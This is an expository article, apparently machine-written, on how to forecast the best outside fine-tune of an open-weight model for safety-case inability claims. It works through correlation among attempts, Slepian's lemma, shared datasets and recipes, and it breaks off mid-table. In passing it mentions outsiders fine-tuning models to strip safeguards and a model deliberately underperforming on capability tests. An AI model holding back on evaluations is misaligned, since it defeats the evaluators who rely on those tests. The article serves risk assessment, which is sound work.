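# Correlated and cumulative fine-tuning of released AI models: shared recipes, leaderboards and model merging

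## Why the number of outside attempts matters

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data or new rewards. After a company releases a language model, people outside the company fine-tune it for purposes ranging from answering medical questions to stopping the model from refusing certain requests. Some of them may bring out abilities that the company's own tests missed. If such an ability is dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through an attack on a power grid, one success among thousands of failures can be enough, because others can copy the successful model. The best outside attempt is therefore a much better guide to the risk than the average one. How good the best attempt will be depends on how many people try, how widely their results vary, how closely they imitate one another and how much they build on each other's work.

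### Base models and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The base model is the model that a company releases and outsiders start from. Researchers often use that term only for a model that has just finished its initial training on general text, but here it also covers finished chat and reasoning models. A downstream attempt is one effort by someone other than the original developer to improve the base model, either by fine-tuning it or by combining several models derived from it.

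Outsiders have two main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual order, which is to teach the basics of a domain with supervised examples and then improve on them with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning requires good demonstrations, so some person or system must already be able to do the task. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score results, but it makes little progress on a task that the model never completes even by chance.

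There is also the matter of how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of expensive computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction beside them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is the rank, and people keep it small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, the outsider trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%.

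The saving comes with little loss of performance. On tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points when both follow the same careful procedure, according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). In one reinforcement-learning experiment in *SRPO* (2026), adapters reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 1.3% of the trainable parameters and about a third of the memory. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that in reinforcement learning even adapters of minimal rank perform about as well as full updates. Adapters do worse when a model has to absorb a lot of new text. Still, for many purposes a competent outsider no longer needs a company's hardware, which is one reason to expect many attempts.

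### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

What outsiders can do also depends on whether they have the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. A developer that keeps the weights can still sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads training data, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access between closed and open, and puts the critical boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights. Before that point, the developer can still update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

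A company that hosts a fine-tuning service can stop offering it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot shut off attempts to fine-tune them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. People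 have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Hosted fine-tuning can also be abused, and Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used it to draw harmful behaviour out of closed models, but the provider controls the service through which those attempts pass.

### The inability claim

A developer can justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the technique in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI researchers have borrowed it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible arguments for an AI system into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, restrictions would stop it, it would behave well even if it were able to cause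 one, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. The second and third depend on the weights being secure, so a developer that publishes its weights can't use them. Until there are AI advisers worth deferring to, that developer is left mostly with the argument that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe.

An inability claim holds that a model cannot do some dangerous thing even when others modify it. Such a claim is hard to prove. One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt, that the model refused, or that a more advanced system held back on purpose. A developer making an inability claim therefore first fine-tunes its own model on the dangerous task, or on a safe stand-in for it, and then tests it again. If the model still fails after this elicitation run, the failure is much stronger evidence of inability.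 *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an elicitation run that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss before releasing it. Inability claims are getting harder to make for the strongest models. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced states build weapons of mass destruction, and that the company expected such risks to become even harder to rule out.

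*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim down into concrete scenarios and focuses on those that require the least skill, reasoning that if the model cannot help with easy attacks, hard ones are unlikely to be a concern. In the example scenario, the model enables a technically minded amateur with up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a junior security professional could. The developer then replaces the real attack with proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. It sets a pass mark that separates the amateur from the professional, and the model scores below it.

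The model's low score supports the conclusion only if the evaluators' efforts to elicit its capabilities at least matched what the attacker could foreseeably achieve. Outsiders threaten this assumption. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep refining prompts, fine-tuning and supporting software until the returns diminish. They also suggest watching public leaderboards to see what improvements people are applying to similar models. They concede that this can fail because some people keep their improvements to themselves, and because a state may hold better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. They propose a conservative pass mark to address both problems.

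The template also lets the required effort depend on the attacker, so a scenario with an unsophisticated attacker may need only limited elicitation. That looks too lenient for an open-weight model, because an amateur with $1,000 can download a version that someone more skilled has fine-tuned. The relevant comparison is with the best version that anyone will make available while people are still using the model.

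Clymer and colleagues come closer to this by making it a separate premise that the system stays incapable as people modify it after release. They say a developer can support this premise by continuing to monitor the model's abilities, which requires secure weights, or by forecasting them and showing a comfortable margin of safety. Only forecasting is possible for open weights, and developers have so far disclosed little about how they would do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for its account of how later enhancements enter into its capability assessments. The framework included a "safety buffer" but little explanation of how the company sets its width.

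### The best of n independent attempts

The simplest forecast treats each downstream attempt as a random draw. Suppose that n people fine-tune the same base model and none of them looks at what the others are doing. The true performance of each result comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Call σ the spread. Only the best of the n results counts, and its expected value is

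expected best = μ + σ · eₙ

where eₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find eₙ, note that the chance that all n draws fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest draw, and averaging over it gives

eₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with φ the bell curve itself. No one appears to have a closed formula for this integral for general n, as Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, observes, but computers evaluate it easily. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a lookup table with 1.5388 for ten draws and 2.5076 for a hundred. For larger numbers Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, supply a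 handy approximation, (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which works up to a hundred million draws and agrees with the last two rows below to within about 0.01.

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in spreads above the mean | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The expected best grows very slowly with the number of attempts. The chance that a normal draw exceeds x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the level that about one attempt in n exceeds is near √(2 ln n). By the approximation above, doubling the expected best of a hundred attempts would take about two million independent attempts.

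If fine-tuned versions of a model score 40% on average on a test of hacking skill, with a spread of 3 percentage points, the best of a hundred versions should score about 47.5% and the best of ten thousand about 51.6%. Making a hundred times as many attempts therefore adds about four points. Doubling the spread to 6 points with only a hundred attempts raises the expected best score to 55%, so over this range the variety of the attempts matters more than their number.

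The same scale gives a first idea of the margin that an inability claim needs. The best of a developer's own ten attempts should be 1.54 spreads above the mean. The best attempt from a thousand equally skilled outsiders should be 3.24 above it, which is 1.7 spreads higher. The developer may well have better data and far more computing power, which would raise the mean of its attempts and narrow or close the gap. But the table gives averages, and the actual best will beat its expected value a little under half the time. The table also assumes a normal curve. If a rare attempt can succeed by much more than that curve allows, the number of attempts matters more than the table suggests.

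A larger problem is the word "independent", and it fails in two ways.

Attempts resemble one another because people start from the same popular datasets and copy the same recipes (the data, training method and settings that go into an attempt). A thousand exact copies of one attempt count as one attempt, so their expected best is just the mean. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, includes a theorem for less extreme cases, sometimes called Slepian's lemma. It compares two groups of normal variables, all with mean zero. If the mean squared difference between every pair in the first group is no larger than that between the matching pair in the second, then the first group's expected maximum is no higher than the second's. Attempts that share causes differ from each other by less than independent attempts with the same spread, so resemblance lowers the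 expected best.

Attempts also build on one another. Many people start from somebody else's fine-tune, or combine several, so the mean of their results is no longer that of the original model. This can raise the expected best result by a lot. The best of two hundred independent attempts should be about 2.75 spreads above the original mean. If a hundred people try first, and another hundred then start from the best result, with the same spread and nothing lost on the way, the best should reach twice 2.51, or about 5 spreads. Matching that with independent attempts would take about two million of them. These assumptions are optimistic, since people have to recognise which result really is the best, and the second hundred may find less left to gain. It is also hard in practice to separate attempts that resemble one another from attempts that build on one another, because publishing a good model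 with its recipe makes it easier both to copy and to improve on.

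## How similarity among attempts lowers the best result

When many people fine-tune a model on the same dataset, the dataset's strengths and gaps affect all of their results. These shared effects can raise or lower the results together, but they can't put one ahead of the others. How much this lowers the expected best result depends on how much of the variation in results comes from common causes.

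### A common part and an individual part

Write the true performance of attempt i as

Xᵢ = μ + σ · (√ρ · Z₀ + √(1−ρ) · Zᵢ)

where Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z₀ is the common part, which has the same value for everyone and stands for things like a popular dataset or a standard set of training settings. Zᵢ is the individual part: one person's own data, adjustments and luck. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation.

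The square roots keep the variance of Xᵢ fixed for any ρ, because variances of independent quantities add, giving σ²(ρ + 1 − ρ) = σ². Two different attempts share only Z₀, so their covariance is ρσ² and their correlation is ρ.

Since the common part is the same number in every attempt, it comes out of the maximum:

best = μ + σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1−ρ) · max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)

On average Z₀ is zero, so the middle term drops out of the expected value, leaving

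expected best = μ + σ · √(1−ρ) · eₙ

with the same eₙ as for independent attempts. Correlation therefore shrinks the expected lead of the best attempt over the mean by the factor √(1−ρ), however many attempts there are.

For 1,000 attempts, eₙ is 3.24. If all attempts share half the variation (ρ = 0.5), the expected best falls to 0.707 × 3.24 = 2.29 standard deviations above the mean. About 56 independent attempts would do as well, according to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. At ρ = 0.9, the expected best is 1.02, about the same as for 4 independent attempts. These correlations are illustrations, not estimates of how similar real fine-tunes are.

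| Correlation ρ | Expected best of 1,000, in spreads above the mean | Independent attempts with the same expected best | Independent attempts worth as much for estimating an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | about 570 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.71 | about 180 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | about 56 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | about 16 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | about 4 | 1.1 |

The third column gives the effective number of attempts, which is how many independent attempts would give the same expected best result as the correlated ones. At ρ = 0.5 this number has fallen by 94%, but the expected best has fallen by only 29%, because eₙ grows slowly with the number of attempts. On the hacking test with a mean of 40% and a spread of 3 points, the best of a thousand attempts should score 49.7% if they are independent, 46.9% if ρ = 0.5, and 43.1% if ρ = 0.9.

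For large n, eₙ is close to √(2 ln n), so the effective number is very roughly n^(1−ρ). This approximation is too rough to replace the table, since it gives 32 instead of 56 for the middle case, but it shows that the effective number grows without limit as n increases, as long as ρ is below 1. At ρ = 0.5, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises the effective number from about 56 to about 190.

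### Averages lose more than maxima

The last column of the table comes from a different formula, and it is easy to use in the wrong place. Survey statisticians have long known that questioning ten members of one household reveals less about a country than questioning ten strangers. For estimating an average, n results with correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, no number of attempts is worth more than two.

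Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this formula to language models that answer the same question many times. They note that it is exact for estimating average accuracy but does not describe the chance that at least one answer is right. They analysed logs in which models tried each mathematics problem up to 10,000 times. Some problems were much harder than others, so tries at the same problem tended to succeed or fail together, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. For estimating a model's average accuracy on the benchmark, 10,000 tries at a problem gave about as much information as two independent ones. Yet on a set of grade-school problems, the same tries included a correct answer to nearly every problem.

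Correlated errors also reduce the effective size of panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models and found that the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, the expected best score from nine fine-tuning attempts would still match that from about five independent attempts.

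A developer who used the survey formula in a safety case would seriously underestimate the best result. Under that formula, a thousand attempts with ρ = 0.5 count as only two independent attempts, which gives an expected best of 0.56 spreads above the mean instead of the correct 2.29.

### Slepian's inequality

In practice, some pairs of attempts are more alike than others. Two people may use the same dataset with different training methods, while a third shares only the base model with them. No single ρ describes such a group, but Slepian's lemma still applies. It implies that, for normal variables with equal means and variances, increasing the correlation between any pair never raises the expected maximum.

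The lemma depends only on the mean squared difference within each pair, which here is 2σ²(1−ρᵢⱼ), where ρᵢⱼ is the pair's correlation. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the lemma by gradually blending one group of variables into another while tracking the expected value of a smoothed maximum. At every stage, the mean squared differences in the two groups determine whether this expected value rises or falls, so if every pair's difference is smaller in one group, the expected value can move in only one direction.

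When the variances are equal, the theorem also holds for probabilities. The lecture notes *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) describe the group with larger distances between its members as having a "stochastically larger maximum". If each attempt's own chances stay the same, more correlation never makes it more likely that at least one attempt will reach a dangerous level of ability, wherever that level is set.

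If results are normally distributed, deliberately trying different things can do little better than making independent attempts. A thousand attempts can't all be negatively correlated with one another by more than 1/999, and that would raise the expected best by about 0.05%. For any pattern of correlation, *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves a looser limit of about 1.58 times the expected best of independent attempts. In practice, variety helps by avoiding the loss from copying.

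### Recipe families

A community seldom follows just one recipe. More often, several recipes have many followers each. Suppose 1,000 attempts fall into 20 families of 50, with half the variance between families and half within them. Attempt i in family k is then

Xₖᵢ = μ + σ · (√0.5 · Aₖ + √0.5 · Bₖᵢ)

where Aₖ is the quality of the family's recipe and Bₖᵢ is what the individual adds. Attempts in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and attempts in different families have none.

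One way to choose a model is to take the family with the best recipe and then the best attempt within it. The expected best of 20 draws is 1.87 and of 50 draws is 2.25, so this model's expected score is 0.707 × (1.87 + 2.25) = 2.91 spreads above the mean. The best model overall must be at least as good, and may be better because a family with a slightly worse recipe can contain an exceptional attempt. By Slepian's inequality, the expected score of the best model overall can't exceed the 3.24 for independent attempts. Treating the score of the best model in each family as roughly normal gives an estimate of about 3.05.

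If all thousand people used one recipe, the figure would be 2.29. Twenty recipes therefore recover at least about two-thirds of the loss from copying, and most of that gain comes from the first few. Two families of 500 would reach at least 2.55, and five families of 200 at least 2.76. Even if 900 people copy one recipe, the other 100 alone should reach 2.51, provided that each tries something different and their attempts are as good on average.

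The average correlation across all pairs is a poor summary of such a community. In the example with 20 families, the average is only about 0.025, because fewer than 5% of pairs are in the same family. If that correlation were spread evenly over all pairs, the expected best would be 3.20, but concentrating it within families lowers the expected best further.

Recipes can also overlap in part, as when each person mixes two datasets from a common pool. Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, model this pattern with one normal variable for every pair of items, where two variables are correlated only if their pairs share an item. That correlation can be at most one half. They show that for a very large pool, the maximum behaves like that of independent variables unless the correlation is extremely close to this limit. A pool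 of 45 datasets is not very large by this standard, but it allows 990 pairs. Even in the worst case, where the result depends only on the two datasets and not on the person mixing them, the best pair should be about 2.84 spreads above the mean. Mixing datasets from a modest pool can thus produce more useful variety than a thousand small variations on one recipe.

### Uncertainty about the whole group

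Copying lowers the expected best result. It also makes that result harder to predict, because the common part averages zero but its value in any actual case is unknown beforehand. At ρ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.75 spreads, compared with 0.35 for independent attempts.

The discount for correlation applies when σ covers everything that could have turned out differently, including which recipe became popular. If a researcher instead measures how widely scores vary among a thousand fine-tunes that all use the popular recipe, the common part is the same in all of them and doesn't add to the variation. The measured spread is then σ√(1−ρ), which already includes the discount, so applying it again would underestimate the best attempt. The best attempt's expected lead is 3.24 times the measured spread, and the unknown common part adds further uncertainty.

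The next table gives the chance that the best of 1,000 attempts passes a given level. In the middle column, the total spread is fixed and split equally between a part common to all attempts and a part individual to each. In the right-hand column, the individual part stays at full size and a common part of the same size is added.

| Level, in spreads above the mean | Independent attempts | Half the variance common, same total spread | Full individual spread plus an equal common part |
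|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100% | 65% | 88% |
| 3 | 74% | 17% | 59% |
| 4 | 3% | 1% | 24% |

Values in the middle column are never higher than those in the independent column, as Slepian's inequality requires. The expected best can change little or not at all while the chance of passing a given level changes a lot. In the middle column, the expected best is 29% lower than for independent attempts, but the chance of passing level 3 drops from 74% to 17%. The right-hand column has the same expected best as independent attempts, 3.24, but the chance of passing level 4 is about eight times as high. A developer who estimates the spread from one family of similar models, ignoring the variation they share, would badly understate the risk of an unexpectedly high result.

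The formula also treats the common part as luck, as likely to hurt as to help, but people usually copy a recipe because it has worked for someone. For a thousand attempts at ρ = 0.5, similarity lowers the expected best result by 0.95 spreads, or just under 3 points on the hacking test. If the popular recipe raises the average by more than that compared with what people would have come up with alone, the expected best result is still higher than it would have been without copying.

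A developer can learn part of the common value before release by including the popular recipe in its elicitation run. Its attempts then share Z₀ with the outside ones and differ from them only in their individual parts. At ρ = 0.5, the expected gap between the best of its own ten attempts and the best of a thousand outside ones shrinks from 1.7 spreads to 1.2. This works only for recipes that already exist, because one that becomes popular a month after release has its own common part.

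### Results that do not follow the bell curve

The exact factor √(1−ρ) depends on the normal distribution, which real fine-tunes follow only loosely. Many fine-tunes come out broken, and including them can make the forecast far too high. Suppose 80% of attempts work and score 40% on average with a spread of 3 points, while the other 20% are damaged and score around 10%. The overall mean is 34% and the overall spread is about 12 points. With those figures, the formula gives an expected best of 74% for a thousand independent attempts. The actual best will come from the 800 working models and score about 49.5%. The failures widen the overall spread without raising the best score, so a forecast should use the spread among working attempts.

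The formula also doesn't account for a test's maximum score. With a mean of 90% and a spread of 5 points, it gives a best result of 106%. Near the maximum, scores bunch together even if the underlying abilities still differ.

Rare breakthroughs raise the expected best result. For n independent draws from any distribution, *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) puts the classical limit on the expected best at (n−1)/√(2n−1) standard deviations above the mean. For a thousand attempts this is 22.3, about seven times the value for a normal distribution. The expected best comes near this limit only if almost all attempts land slightly below the mean and a very few land far above it. If the results may also be positively correlated in any pattern, the limit rises to about 31.6, so Slepian's inequality doesn't carry over to every distribution.

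Dependence between attempts can help when people divide up the work. Suppose a thousand people each try a different one of a thousand leads, exactly one of which works. Each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the correlation between any two people's results is practically zero, and the group is certain to succeed. If everyone instead picked a lead at random, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

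Copying has the opposite effect, and one result shows this without assuming a bell curve. Bay and Yearick consider attempts that either succeed or fail, where a common cause sets everyone's chance of success and the attempts are otherwise independent. Given a chance θ, all n attempts fail with probability (1−θ)ⁿ. This curve bends upwards, so uncertainty about θ raises the average probability that everyone fails, and a common cause of this kind can only lower the chance of at least one success.

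When many people copy the same recipe, a rare breakthrough can become much less likely even if the correlation between their successes is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the popular recipe can unlock some dangerous ability at all, and that if it can, each user has a 1% chance of success. Each attempt again has a one-in-a-thousand chance overall. A thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, but a thousand users of this recipe would have only a 10% chance, even though the correlation between their successes is just 0.009.

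Correlation between attempts may also rise with task difficulty. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes a program that runs 100 parallel searches for RNA molecules that fold into a required shape. The formula for independent searches predicts well how soon one will succeed on easy targets, but it fails on hard ones because the searches arrive at the same partial designs and get stuck on the same faults. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, correlation measured on tasks where most attempts succeed will underestimate the correlation on dangerous tasks where most attempts fail.

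## Where the similarity comes from: shared base models, datasets and recipes

The correlations used so far were illustrations. The real correlation depends on what people share when they fine-tune the same model. Many train on the same public datasets, or on answers written by the same stronger model. Some leave a popular training library on its default settings or let an AI coding agent plan the run. Public records contain plenty of evidence of this overlap, but much less about how similar it makes the resulting models.

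### Popular base models

Most sharing of open-weight models happens on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload or download a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 49.6% of all downloads there to 2,875 models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on the site, so roughly one model in 650 accounts for half the downloads. A popular base model attracts more fine-tuning attempts, and those attempts are probably more alike because everyone who starts from that model can use the same guides and example scripts.

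The number of derivatives overstates the number of attempts at fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues found that IBM's Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct derivatives, but thirteen were quantized copies, which store the same model with less precise numbers to save memory.

Fine-tuning leaves much of the base model in place. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a statistical test that can identify models derived from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct even after heavy fine-tuning in different domains and languages. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between models that had the same base and safety training and differed only in the order of the training examples. The correlation was 0.81 when the bases came from separate training runs on the same data.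 The experiment measured refusals rather than ability, and it used the same fine-tuning recipe throughout.

When a developer releases one model, every attempt starts from the same base. The mean, μ, covers what the developer already knows about that base, and the common part of the results covers what the developer doesn't know, such as how well the model will respond to training in a new domain.

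### Datasets and the models that write them

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) mapped where fine-tuning datasets come from. They started with 83 popular datasets and had AI agents read the documentation of each to find the earlier datasets it drew on, then repeated the process for those. The map has 430 datasets and 971 links. MATH, a collection of competition problems, feeds directly into 19 other datasets, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into 14. NuminaMath, which is derived from both, feeds into 13. Li and colleagues say that datasets built entirely from scratch have become rare.

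Reuse is less concentrated outside mathematics. The most reused general-purpose dataset, FLAN, feeds into only seven others. The number of new general-purpose sources with no traceable ancestor fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of saturation. Part of that fall may come from the method, which traces backwards from popular datasets. A source published in 2025 has had little time to be included in one.

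Datasets with different names can share much of their content. In open-instruct-v1, an extreme case, 46% of the examples are redundant because the same source enters by more than one route. Only 17 of the 83 starting datasets have more than 1% redundancy, but this count includes only exact matches, so it misses reworded problems. The earlier estimate for people who mix pairs of datasets from a common pool assumed that the datasets were unrelated. Because so many of them derive from the same sources, mixing will produce less variety than that estimate implies.

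Larger datasets are not always more varied. Li and colleagues compared datasets by their Vendi score, which can be read as the number of effectively different items in a collection. OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million examples, scored 133, while a collection of 570,000 examples that they drew only from original sources scored 452. Someone can therefore build an unusual training set from public material, but they have to trace where the material came from.

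These links connect datasets to other datasets, so they don't show how many people trained models on each one. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) comes closer to measuring this for one narrow task, classifying text as positive or negative. Of 500 popular models, only about 15% had documented training data. About 72% of those, or roughly 55 models, were trained on the same three datasets.

Many datasets also keep old questions and have a stronger model write new answers. Models trained on these datasets then share a teacher as well as questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found evidence that students pick up some of their teacher's particular knowledge. They trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained a copy of each student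 on the correct labels. On questions that the teacher got right and the comparison model got wrong, the teacher's student got 42% right. Outsiders usually pick a teacher stronger than the student, which presumably passes on more.

Using a different teacher may add less variety than hoped. Goel and colleagues also compared the mistakes of 130 models released by their original developers, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even between models from different companies.

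### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

The broadest evidence that people change models in similar ways comes from Laufer and colleagues. They treated Hugging Face as a set of family trees, in which a model fine-tuned from another is its child and models fine-tuned from the same parent are siblings. For this analysis, they left out merged models, adapters and quantized copies. They compared models by their metadata, the short structured record that the site keeps for each one, which includes the licence, task, supported languages and software library.

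To compare two records, they turned each into a list of numbers, one for each common term. A term counts for more if it appears often in that record and for less if it appears in most others. If v and w are the two lists, then

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

which is 1 when the records have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The trees contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, too many to check one by one, so Laufer and colleagues estimated the averages from samples. They repeated the analysis with two other measures of similarity, and again on model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe their models. All six versions gave the same general picture.

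Related models had much more similar records than models picked at random, as one would expect. Surprisingly, siblings were more alike, on average, than parent and child. More generally, models in the same generation tended to be the most alike, followed by models one generation apart, then two.

Random change would produce the opposite. Take a single entry in the record, such as the licence, and let m be the chance that a child's entry differs from its parent's. Parent and child then agree with probability 1 − m. Suppose that each changed entry becomes one of k alternatives, all equally likely, and that siblings change independently. They agree if both kept the parent's entry or if both happened to switch to the same new one, which has probability

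(1 − m)² + m²/k

With m = 0.6 and ten alternatives, parent and child agree 40% of the time and siblings only about 20%, because two sets of random changes separate siblings rather than one. If everyone who makes a change makes the same one, k is 1 and siblings agree 52% of the time. They then agree with each other more often than with their parent, because most of them have made the same change.

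With k alternatives, siblings agree more often than parent and child only when m, the share of children that change, is greater than k/(k+1). That means more than half the children must change when there is one alternative, and more than ten in eleven when there are ten, so random change is a poor explanation of the result.

Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from commercial and restrictive ones towards permissive ones, and that 84% of all licence changes fit a single ordering. They also found that lists of supported languages shrink, usually towards English alone. But only about 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, and about 23% have a different task. Both figures are well below half, so by the formula these entries probably don't explain why siblings are so alike. Much of the effect must come from other parts of the record, such as language lists and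 the tags that software adds.

The average also gives a lot of weight to a few large families. A model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings, while one with two children contributes a single pair. This weighting is fine for studying very popular base models, but the result may not hold for a typical one.

A more serious limitation is that metadata doesn't measure ability. Two models trained on entirely different data can have the same licence, language and task, and one may be far better than the other. Templates also inflate the similarity. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so two cards may match because the same program generated both. The study is good evidence that people who start from the same model share habits, but it can't supply a value for ρ.

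### Training libraries and coding agents

Laufer and colleagues found the template phrase in the model cards of fine-tunes and adapters, but not in those of merged or quantized models. They infer that fine-tuning software generates the cards. If so, a large share of outsiders depend on the same few libraries.

Fine-tuning libraries come with default values for settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. People who keep a library's defaults train with the same settings, so a poor default makes all their models worse. However, the model cards don't show how many people keep the defaults, and two people with the same settings can still use very different data.

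Coding agents could have a stronger effect, because one agent may choose the dataset, method and settings. If a thousand people ask the same agent to improve a model at the same task, many will probably get variations on one plan. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on code in general that supports this concern. It found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the randomness of the output did not restore the variety. Using another company's agent may not help much either, if strong models are as similar as Goel and colleagues' results suggest.

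Agents can also make attempts more varied, because one person with an agent can now run twenty recipes in the time that one used to take. Most of the benefit of variety comes from the first few distinct recipes. Attempts will still become more alike if most people accept the agent's first plan instead of asking for several different ones and running them all.

### Do the results themselves move together?

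Kim and colleagues measured how often 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard made the same mistakes on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. With accuracy and size held constant, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more.

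The leaderboard included many fine-tunes by outsiders, but Kim and colleagues did not separate the descendants of a single base model. Models with the same architecture may not share a base, because a company can train several of them separately. Kim and colleagues also selected from the 500 most accurate entries, which leaves out unsuccessful models. On a second leaderboard, a Llama model that handles images and the related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with an average of 60% for all pairs. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a common base can have a strong effect.

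Goel and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing each model only with models from other developers, so that copying between models would not distort the trend.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned models on small classification tasks. They trained eight language models on the same financial news and found widespread correlation between their errors. Some of this correlation would have appeared even with different training data, because every model makes errors on hard questions. They also fine-tuned each of several base models on different datasets. A base model that did well on one sentiment task tended to do well on the others, but sentiment results were less closely related to results for sorting news by topic. This experiment compares different base models, so it doesn't show how a thousand fine-tuning attempts on the same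 base would vary.

The most relevant study here is *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025). Using about 145 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, the researchers tried to predict each descendant's scores by averaging those of its closest relatives. The predictions correlated with the actual scores as follows.

| Test | Correlation between predicted and actual scores |
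|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.37 |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 0.61 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.43 |
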